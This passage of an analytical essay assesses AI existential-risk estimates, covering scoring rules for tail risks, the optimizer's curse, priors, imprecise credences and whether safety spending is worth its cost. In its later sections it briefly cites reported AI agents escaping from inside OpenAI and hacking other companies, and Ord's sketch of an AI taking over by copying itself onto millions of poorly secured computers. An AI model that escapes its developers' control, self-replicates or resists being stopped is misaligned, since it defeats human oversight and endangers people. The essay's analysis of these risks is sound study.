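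Narayanan and Kapoor describe their objection as empirical, so better evidence could overturn it, though they don't expect that soon. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a research organisation and called for evidence on AI's progress and effects, including the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves.

### Track records

Narayanan and Kapoor think skill at predicting elections probably doesn't carry over to predicting AI extinction. They expect that most people would, for the same reason, ignore someone with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

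They do trust a forecaster's record on AI milestones, such as test scores, as evidence of skill at predicting later ones. Hickman goes further and suggests giving less weight to people who dismiss AI as hype if its progress keeps surprising them. That is reasonable when their low estimate of the risk depends on their expecting slow progress. It is much less relevant to the sceptics in the 2023 debate, who expected very capable AI this century but doubted that it would end in catastrophe.

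Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring might avoid the long wait for answers, but they doubt it would work well for AI. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another. Because the 2022 tournament's medians are now public, participants in a future tournament could start from those and adjust them slightly. Their answers might then agree more closely even if nobody had learned anything.

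### A thought experiment about rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical argument is that scoring rules cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates tail risks (risks of very low probability and very large harm). They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

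Narayanan and Kapoor say that F, the better forecaster, would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. The logarithmic score here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and lower is better for both scores. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

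These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. That assumption causes most of the difficulty, because luck on ordinary questions then hides the tiny difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, this luck cancels out. When an event has a true probability of 60%, both forecast 60% and get the same score whatever happens. Their scores differ only on tail questions, here those with a true probability below 1%.

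The recalculation below is original but keeps the other assumptions in their essay. It uses the Brier score and a question with a true probability of 0.4%.

- If the event doesn't happen, F scores 0.004² = 0.000016 and G scores 0.01² = 0.0001, so F gains 0.000084 on G.
- If it does happen, F scores 0.996² = 0.992 and G scores 0.99² = 0.980, so F loses 0.012 to G.
- Weighting these by 99.6% and 0.4% gives F an average gain of 0.000036, which equals (0.01 − 0.004)².

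Averaged over all true probabilities between 0 and 1%, F's gain is 0.01²/3, or about 0.000033 per tail question. Only one question in a hundred is a tail question, so the average over all questions is about 0.00000033. The number of questions needed is roughly:

1.645² × variance of the gain per question / (average gain per question)²

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. If F and G answer different questions, the variance is about 0.078, and the formula gives about 2 trillion questions. If they answer the same questions, the variance falls to about 0.0000000033, and the formula gives about 81,000 questions. The same steps work for the logarithmic score.

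| What F and G answer | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| The same questions, all of them tail questions | 1,100 | 810 |

The first row gives a higher figure for the logarithmic score than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because they worked only with orders of magnitude and dropped the constant factors. The figures in the last row are slightly too low because the formula assumes a bell curve, which fits poorly when only about five events would happen in a thousand tail questions. Correcting for this raises them to about 1,000 for the Brier score and 1,400 for the logarithmic score.

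So the exaggeration can be detected in principle, but a weaker version of the argument still holds, because no forecaster has a record of a thousand resolved tail questions on anything like AI catastrophe. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions with true probabilities of 20% to 80%. F and G would have identical records on those questions, so a good score there doesn't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% is too high.

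Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If G says 1% for events whose real chance is 1 in a million, about 300 independent questions are enough to show that the forecasts are too high, because if they were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the 300 events happened. Ruling out a forecast of 1 in 1,000 in the same way takes about 3,000 questions. But someone who passed this test on shipwrecks and volcanoes might still be wrong about AI, so the similarity of the test questions to AI catastrophe matters more than which score the organisers use.

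### Does the logarithmic score reward rounding up?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score pushes forecasts of rare events upwards. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. They infer that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk should report the higher end of the plausible range.

That doesn't follow for a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The overall probability is the mean of the three, 3.7%. The table gives the forecaster's expected logarithmic score, where lower is better.

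| What the forecaster reports | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the low end) | 0.257 |
| 1% (the median) | 0.180 |
| 3.7% (the mean) | 0.158 |
| 10% (the high end) | 0.187 |

Reporting the mean is best, and reporting the high end is worse than reporting the median. Narayanan and Kapoor say this in a footnote and add that the median might be closer to what people normally mean by a "true belief". In this example the mean, 3.7%, is nearly four times the median, so the score rewards a number above the middle of the range. But the forecaster should also use 3.7% when placing a bet, so it isn't an exaggeration.

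People may still round their estimates up because they fear the embarrassment of having dismissed a disaster, though no one would be left to criticize them after extinction. A forecaster who is scored only if humanity survives does best by reporting a zero probability of extinction, so scoring such forecasts directly would give forecasters an incentive to lower their estimates.

### Which way people err

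Forecasters can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to scoring. titotal lists eight reasons why estimates of existential risk vary so much, several of which could either raise or lower an estimate.

Even a lot of data may not help much to estimate extinction risk. Researchers fitted a curve to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that an attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the curve fits death tolls across about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

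These forecasts can also be wrong by a very large amount. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion or so, but nothing similar limits a guess about the chance of extinction from bioterrorism.

One common mistake, which titotal calls humility bias, makes people overestimate the chance of rare events. A man who knows little about volcanoes might be asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

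Ord's starting range of 5% to 95% for humans losing control to more capable AI is open to the same complaint. But scientific evidence on eruptions shows that the man's 5% is too high. There is no comparable evidence on AI more capable than people, so one can't tell whether Ord's range is too high or about right.

Splitting an event into steps can also make a forecast too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance at each of six stages. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver probably didn't account for the fact that a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones. People may also underestimate a danger because they expect the future to resemble the present, or because the danger is distressing to think about.

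Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons for overestimates. They find the reasons for underestimates less persuasive and deliberately omit them because they think those who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. That view about policy doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low overall.

### The optimizer's curse

A forecaster with no bias can still overestimate the greatest risk on a list. Suppose someone estimates several quantities, with errors as likely to be too high as too low, and then picks the largest estimate. Estimates that are too high are more likely to be picked, so the one picked is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The highest bidder at an auction often pays too much for the same reason.

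Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, gives figures for options that are all equally good. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about two with thirty. The effect is smaller when the options differ in quality, because the best one can then come first without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper changed some numbers but confirmed this pattern.

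The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes people too optimistic about the value of the option they choose, but that option may still be the best one available. The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet if all the estimates are equally noisy, but if some are much noisier than others, an option with a lower but more reliable estimate may be a better choice.

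### titotal's model of ranked threats

In June 2026 titotal applied this idea to lists of existential risks such as Ord's. The model is a computer simulation with four steps.

1. Draw 100 threats at random. None has a true risk below 1 in 10 million, and each tenfold increase in risk makes threats ten times rarer.
2. Multiply each true risk by a random error, so that about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Overestimates and underestimates are equally likely.
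3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare it with that threat's true risk.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.

In a typical run, the top threat appears to have about a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity when its true chance is about 1 in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of about 60,000. It is this large because the biggest of 100 random errors is usually about two and a half standard deviations above the average. Each standard deviation here is a factor of 100, so the biggest error is a factor of about 100,000. Most of the true risks differ by much less than that, so the threat that ranks first has nearly always been overestimated.

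titotal chose the size of the errors by looking at how widely groups of forecasters disagree, and chose the pattern of true risks because wars, earthquakes and many other dangers follow a similar one. The result depends heavily on some of these choices.

| Change to the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| None | About 60,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 times |
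| 1,000 threats | About 1 million times |
| Typical error of one factor of ten instead of two | About 100 times lower than without the change |
| Typical error of 1.5 factors of ten, and true risks more spread out | Over 100 times |
| Every threat underestimated by an average factor of 1,000 | About 10 times |

titotal uses 100 threats, far more than Ord listed, to allow for those that people considered and dismissed, since any of them could have made the list if someone had overestimated it.

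The factor of 60,000 describes the typical case, but a decision-maker needs the expected risk. In titotal's model, a threat estimated at 1% typically has a true risk of about 1 in 3 million, but a few such threats are much more dangerous and raise the average to about 1 in 85,000. (These two figures are also original calculations from titotal's inputs.) Converting the 1% estimate to an expected risk therefore means dividing it by about 850, which is still a very large correction.

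In the simulation, errors in the estimates can also put threats in the wrong order. titotal ran a version with 50 well-understood threats and 50 speculative ones. The true risks followed the same pattern in both groups, but the speculative estimates had errors twice as large on a logarithmic scale. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, so someone who accepted the simulation's assumptions could start from his figures and still conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger.

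### How the prior determines the correction

The standard remedy for the curse is to combine each estimate with a prior, a belief about how large such risks usually are. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, true risks centre on 1 in 100,000 (10<sup>−5</sup>) and their spread equals the typical error in the estimates. The prior and the estimate then get equal weight, so an estimate of 1 in 10 (10<sup>−1</sup>) is corrected to the midpoint on that scale, 1 in 1,000 (10<sup>−3</sup>).

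With other assumptions, the same estimate of 1 in 10 gives very different results.

| Centre of the true risks | Typical error compared with the spread of true risks | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Twice as large | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Equal | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Half as large | 1 in 63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Equal | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 1 in 32 |

These figures are medians, and the mean can be far higher. If the spread and the typical error in the second row are both two orders of magnitude, the true risk could easily be much larger or smaller than 1 in 1,000, and the expected risk is still 3% or 4%. If both are one order of magnitude, the expected risk is about 0.4%. So even someone who accepts the low prior and the correction may not end up very far below Ord's estimate.

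A reader of titotal's post objected that the choice of inputs fully explains the result. Nearly all the true risks in the model lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, while the estimates span a much wider range. Before anyone looks at the evidence for a given threat, the inputs imply only a 1 in a million chance that its true risk is above 10%. titotal replied that the top threat is still overestimated more than a hundredfold when the true risks are more spread out and the errors smaller. That is a fair answer about the curse, but it doesn't show that AI belongs among threats that are almost all tiny.

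Nobody can measure the right prior. titotal admits that the model's pattern comes from comparing small and large events of one kind, such as earthquakes, whereas the model compares different kinds of danger. The charity evaluator GiveWell has much more evidence for its adjustments, because it can use many other trials to judge how often a trial's results hold up. It cut its estimate for treating children for intestinal worms by a factor of about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. titotal asks how large the cut should be for an estimate with no trials behind it. On the website Coverage Critic, a former GiveWell analyst argues that it is a mistake to treat all uncertainty as precise probabilities, which, if true, would make the prior as doubtful as the estimate it is supposed to correct.

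The errors also matter less if many people make them independently, because combining the estimates partly cancels them. The tournament's superforecasters and AI specialists all ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction, which would be surprising if random errors had produced the ranking. titotal suggests that they share an error passed on from a small group of early thinkers. One of those thinkers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, ranked a war fought with nanotechnology as the top threat in 1999 and expected it by 2015. This shared influence is plausible, but it is a historical claim that the simulation can't test.

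Another reader argued that the model leaves out learning. Several people came to worry about AI because of specific arguments, often before anyone had ranked it against other dangers, and have since been able to compare those arguments with real systems. Strong enough evidence about AI should override a prior based on threats in general, but moving from a probability of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 requires evidence about 11,000 times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't.

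Some relevant evidence has appeared since Ord wrote. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay marking a year since the book of the same name, describes AI agents that got onto the internet from inside OpenAI and later hacked other companies. Incidents like these make it easier to believe that capable systems will sometimes act against their developers' wishes, but they are much weaker evidence that such systems could permanently take control.

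## Acting under deep uncertainty: the defence of the estimates

Under deep uncertainty, neither data nor an agreed model determines the probabilities. Many people who publish estimates of AI risk accept that their subject is deeply uncertain, but they defend their estimates on practical grounds, because donors and governments have to make decisions about AI before better evidence exists.

### Numbers and vague words

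Ord published his figures partly because he thought a word like "serious" was too vague. Molly Hickman made a similar argument in a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, citing a survey in which 23 NATO officers disagreed widely about what common phrases for likelihood meant. Hickman adds that critics of the numbers also make claims about likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they do not say by how much.

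Two people can also use numbers to find where they disagree. Hickman's imagined sceptic gives the AI-enabled attack on the US power grid a 1% chance. Someone who puts existential risk at 10% might give the same attack an 80% chance. The two can later find out who was right about the attack, which nobody can do for extinction.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people interpret numbers as differently as they interpret words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Her use of the label bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor would use it only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers interpret as vague fears again.

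The story about Khan supports Hickman at least as well. If Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have noticed how much she and the experts disagreed. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare number doesn't show how good its basis is. An insurer's 10% and Ord's 10% look the same, though the insurer's rests on thousands of accidents and Ord's on one person's judgment. They want forecasters to publish their reasoning too, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so.

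### Ranges in place of single numbers

A forecaster can also admit to a weak basis for an estimate by giving a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, when the evidence does not determine a single one. Someone whose credence is "10% to 80%" has no best guess within that range, whereas Ord's factor of three surrounds a best guess.

The philosopher Adam Elga argues against such ranges in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers think the evidence supports only a range for the probability that the next object is toothpaste, perhaps 10% to 80%.

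Elga's argument uses two bets, which the stranger offers one straight after the other. The person knows in advance that both are coming.

| | If the next object is toothpaste | If it is anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against toothpaste | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet on toothpaste | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets together | Win $5 | Win $5 |

The bet against toothpaste loses $5 on average if the chance of toothpaste is 80%, and the bet on it loses $7.50 on average if the chance is 10%. Someone whose credence covers both figures therefore seems free to refuse each bet when it is offered, but refusing both means giving up a certain gain of $5.

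Nobody with a single probability would do that. The bet against toothpaste is worth taking if the probability of toothpaste is below 60%, and the bet on toothpaste if it is above 40%, so at least one of them is worth taking whatever the probability. Elga concludes that rational people should have precise credences.

A standard reply is that the person should compare whole plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both on every probability in the range, so a person who looks ahead will not refuse both. Elga objects that once someone has refused one bet, the other is exactly the same as if it had been offered alone, so it is unclear why the earlier refusal should matter. The reply still seems reasonable, since people often keep to a plan because of what the whole plan achieves.

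If Elga is right, a forecaster must act as if AI risk had one value, but his argument gives no basis for choosing between 10% and 0.01%.

Thorstad thinks that precise probabilities become less suitable as uncertainty grows. In *#18 David Thorstad*, he told the philosophy podcast hosts Pierson and Gibert that many philosophers would replace a single probability with a set of them when they are very unsure. Governments and oil companies that plan 50 or 100 years ahead often go further and use methods that don't require a probability for each outcome. In scenario planning, they work out what they would do in several possible futures. In info-gap decision theory, they ask how wrong their best estimate could be before a plan stops giving an acceptable result.

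The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell worries that people who refuse to quantify a risk will in effect give it no weight. That can happen, but using a range that excludes zero avoids it. A more serious problem is that ranges often leave a decision open. Under a rule called maximality, one option is better than another only if it comes out better on every probability in the range. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* defends this rule, which lets people decide for other reasons when it doesn't settle the choice.

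### Why very low estimates are fragile

Defenders have a separate argument against extremely low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report calculates a tiny risk, the result holds only if the report's argument is sound. The reader should also allow for the chance that it isn't:

Overall risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

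Suppose an argument puts the risk from AI at 1 in 200,000. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and would put the risk at 2% if it does. The overall risk is:

(0.000005 × 0.95) + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.001005

That is about 1 in 1,000, or 200 times the original estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the 1 in 200,000 calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

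Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper faced as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Errors also occur when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

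They also examine a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the US. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Two other researchers did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The argument had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

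When those researchers corrected the flaw, however, their new upper limit on the risk was lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year. A mistake in a reassuring argument does not always mean the danger is greater.

Even so, some claims about tiny risks are hard to accept because the arguments for them may have unknown flaws. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number by itself.

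Critics answer that the 2% in the AI example is just another guess. Ord and colleagues concede that the risk if the argument fails is the hardest part to estimate. The next table varies this input and keeps the other two fixed.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 100 |
| 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 18,000 |
| 0.001% | About 1 in 190,000 |

The overall risk depends almost entirely on the number that nobody can measure, which is what a person would believe about AI without the reassuring argument. People who start from different assumptions will therefore still disagree.

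The argument does show that a sceptic who gives a very low estimate, such as 1 in 200,000, must have a good argument for it and must also think the risk would be very small even if that argument failed. A second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses would help. If each had a 5% chance of being flawed, independently of the other, both would fail only once in 400 times. If the risk were 2% when both failed, the overall risk would drop to about 1 in 18,000. But many arguments for a low risk from AI assume that the world changes slowly, so they could easily fail together.

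This reasoning gives much less support to high estimates. With the same 5% and 2%, Fodor's 0.05% would rise to 0.15% and the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.46%, while Ord's 10% would fall to 9.6%. Anyone who accepts those inputs has a reason to keep their estimate at or above about 1 in 1,000, but not to raise it close to 1 in 10.

### Do 1% and 10% call for the same action?

Ord thinks a reader who puts the risk from AI at 1% should still treat it as a key global priority. He also considers that estimate fairly close to his own 10%, because it does not take much evidence to move from one to the other. By Bayes' rule, the move from 1% to 10% takes evidence about 11 times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. If both estimates lead to the same decisions, most of the dispute about Ord's number has little practical importance.

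One test of this is a hypothetical programme that costs $10 billion and removes a hundredth of the existential risk from AI, whatever that risk is. The calculation counts only the 8 billion people alive today and assumes that a catastrophe would kill them all. At a risk of 10%, the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million lives in expectation at $1,250 each.

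| Estimate of the risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord) | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters in 2022) | 304,000 | About $33,000 |
| 0.05% (Fodor) | 40,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.0005% (the 1 in 200,000 used above) | 400 | $25 million |

Whether these costs are acceptable depends on what else the money could do. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. The programme is equally cost-effective if the risk is 2.5%. A donor who can choose between the two should fund the programme if the risk is 10% and bed nets if it is 1%, so Ord's claim is false for this donor.

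Governments usually spend far more to save a life. Thorstad notes that many of them value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. If the average person has 40 years left, a government that values each year at $50,000 should pay up to $2 million per life. The programme is then worth funding at any risk above about 1 in 16,000, which includes 10%, 1%, 0.38% and even Fodor's 0.05%, but not 1 in 200,000.

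A range of estimates is also enough to decide on when all of it lies on one side of the threshold. Someone whose credence runs from 0.38% to 10% can recommend the programme to the government without choosing a number, because the whole range is above the government's threshold. The same person cannot advise the donor, whose threshold of 2.5% lies inside the range. In info-gap terms, Ord's estimate could be up to 1,600 times too high without changing the government's decision, but only four times too high without changing the donor's.

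Using Ord's 10% may overstate the programme's benefit, because his definition of existential catastrophe includes takeovers that most people survive. A forecaster who thinks everyone would die in only a tenth of existential catastrophes should use the 1% row when counting deaths. The loss of control over humanity's future would still matter, but it would need a separate value.

### The effect of the programme

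The assumption that the programme removes a hundredth of the risk is as unverified as the estimate of the risk, and it affects the answer just as much.

| Share of the risk that $10 billion removes | Risk at which it matches bed nets | Risk at which it meets the government's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 1 in 1,600 |

A donor who fully accepts Ord's 10% should still choose bed nets if the programme works only a tenth as well as the example assumes. If it works ten times better than assumed, the superforecasters' 0.38% is enough to favour the programme, so hardly any donors who follow them should choose bed nets.

 

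There is little evidence about which row is right. The 1% resembles a figure in a biosecurity model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which Thorstad examines. However, they assumed that a 1% cut in biological risk would cost $250 billion, 25 times as much. Greaves and MacAskill, whom Thorstad (2025) quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, suggested that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At that rate, saving each present life costs $12,500, which is more than it costs to save a life with bed nets.

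Greaves and MacAskill's figure is an absolute reduction in risk, so the calculation doesn't require an estimate of the total risk. The total matters in the hypothetical programme only because that programme removes a fixed share of it. Critics and defenders of Ord's 10% may therefore be arguing about the less useful number, since donors need to know how much their money would reduce the risk.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought the effect of a policy especially hard to estimate for AI. That requires a picture of what would happen without the policy, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. Ord also assumes in his 10% estimate that humanity will respond to the danger, and the programme might be part of the response he already expects.

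### Counting future people

Longtermists would object that the example ignores future people, who make up nearly everyone at stake. If the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives, even a risk of 1 in 200,000 gives a cost of $20 per life, far below the cost of saving a life with bed nets. The exact estimate then seems to matter little. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They fear that it would make existential risk everyone's top priority all the time, however weak the evidence.

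Thorstad objects that the calculation ignores other dangers. If the programme saves humanity from AI, something else may still wipe it out in a later century. In one version of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity model, saving a year of life costs between $18 and $50. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. With a 1% risk per century, it stays at $18 to $50. Bed nets cost about $100 per year of life saved, so they are better value only if the overall risk is high.

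*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the danger from AI does not recur every century. If superintelligent AI is impossible, or if people survive its arrival, that danger is over. A well-behaved system might also protect humanity from other threats. This is a reasonable objection to treating the risk as constant, but the protection would have to last for a very long time to restore the enormous values that longtermists calculate.

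### Thorstad's demand for evidence

Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so critics cannot refute the case for high stakes just by showing that it is inconclusive. Thorstad calls this move "the nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that people use it to avoid giving evidence for the 1%.

He points out that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. His example is a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would give it a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. There are countless such claims about the distant future, and since most of them exclude one another, most must have tiny probabilities. A claim needs a supporting argument to justify giving it a higher probability.

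Thorstad applies this mainly to the time of perils hypothesis. The strong form that longtermists need requires risk to fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and then stay low for a million years or more. He sees no reason to assume that the probability of both is near 1%.

He demands the same of high estimates of present risk. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 6)* (2023) says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that showing that something is physically possible is not enough. In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, he argued that humans are very hard to wipe out. When researchers looked closely at asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war, they found extinction unlikely in each case. People then moved their concern to AI and engineered pandemics, where the evidence is thinnest. He thinks that if the dangers people can study keep turning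 out to be small, estimates for the others should fall too.

That pattern is some evidence for a lower estimate. The strength of this evidence depends on whether AI resembles the dangers that researchers have already examined. Unlike an asteroid or a volcano, an AI system could adapt to people's efforts to stop it.

Chappell objects in a comment on Thorstad's post that people disagree about which claims are extraordinary. He finds it extraordinary to be nearly certain that AI could not make humanity much safer. He thinks neither side can presume its own starting assumptions are correct and require extensive evidence from the other. Thorstad came close to accepting this in the interview. He said that by "extraordinary" he just meant implausible, and that asking why a claim is implausible mostly leads back to people's priors.

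The demand is more useful for deciding how to spend money than for settling the probability. Thorstad admires effective altruism's early insistence on randomised trials in global health and fears that the movement has since relaxed its standards. Nobody can run a trial on human extinction, but funders can ask whether a safety method works on present systems before paying to expand it.

### Public justification

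Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts, but not to companies or private donors doing so. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The evidence required therefore depends on the policy as well as on the size of the risk. A government needs some justification for spending taxes on safety research, but a much stronger one for banning a company from publishing its model.

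Kapoor and Narayanan develop this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think an intervention needs more justification if it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They still accept that precaution is sometimes right. They consider export controls on chips modest, but think serious attempts to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would require governments to license AI models and restrict the open release of their weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

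They also doubt that such controls would work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation treaties could rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They warn that controls can hold back useful technology. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

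One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on forecasts replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader accepted that policies should do more good than harm if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to pass the same test if the risk is high.

The objection succeeds against any confident claim that restrictions would increase the danger. A government still owes a public justification to the people it restricts. But a government that imposes no restrictions exposes people to a risk they did not choose, and it owes them a justification too.

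### Measures that pay off across the range

Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called for a broad set of defences, only one of which is making AI systems share human aims. They describe resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on keeping those models from people who would misuse them.

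The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives examples. Governments could pay experts to use AI to look for security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, which often cannot afford to do this themselves. They could also improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials. These measures would help against cyberattacks and engineered viruses whether or not AI played a part.

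The case for measures that also prevent ordinary harms depends much less on the disputed probability. Suppose a $10 billion security programme prevents $12 billion of damage from ordinary cyberattacks. It is worth funding even if the existential risk from AI is zero, and any reduction in that risk is an additional benefit. A government could therefore adopt it without deciding whether Ord or his critics are right.

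There is a precedent in computer security. For years, freely available tools have found software flaws far faster than people can. Attackers could use these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to fix the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that teenagers could for a time bring down major websites. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate over a long period, and that the US government has not cooperated well in this way.

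Resilience has a more basic limit as an answer to Ord. Humanity by definition never recovers from an existential catastrophe, so resilience can only help beforehand, by closing off routes to catastrophe or stopping a smaller disaster from growing. It might help a good deal at that stage. In Ord's sketch of a takeover, the AI system copies itself onto millions of poorly secured computers, and better security would make that harder. But if a system could get around such defences, measures cheap enough to justify when the risk is negligible might be far too weak.

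Some measures are not worthwhile at every risk estimate in the range. Halting the development of more capable AI would be a very expensive mistake if the risk were 1 in 200,000, but might be well worth the cost if it were 10%. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor, summarises their view that drastic measures would make things worse if AI is an ordinary technology. The essay itself argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A government deciding whether to halt development has to judge which of these views is more likely to be right.

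### Inaction as a choice

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. The engineers feared that cold weather would make the launch unsafe, but had too few trials to calculate the risk. Their managers had to decide with the evidence they had. The essay argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. The comparison is limited because postponing a launch by a few days has few drawbacks, which might not be true of delaying AI for years.

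Defenders of the estimates can argue that waiting for better numbers also relies on a judgment about the risk. A government that leaves AI development alone because a 10% estimate is unreliable is still acting as if the risk were low enough to accept, and it has no more reliable estimate to support that.

Thorstad replies that spending money on a speculative danger can also leave people without help they need now. He asks Pierson and Gibert to imagine a wealthy foundation during the Great Depression that refuses to feed hungry people because it is saving its money for future generations. It would probably not have foreseen the Second World War, and might well have spent the money on eugenics, which was popular with rich Americans at the time. People who try to help the distant future can fail to help it, or harm it.

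Neither argument makes action or inaction the default. How bad a mistake would be, and whether people could correct it, depends on the measure. A government that pays for hospital security loses some money if the danger proves small, but it still has safer hospitals. A government that bans open models can lift the ban if the danger proves small, though people lose the benefits of those models in the meantime. If it permits them and the danger proves large, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.
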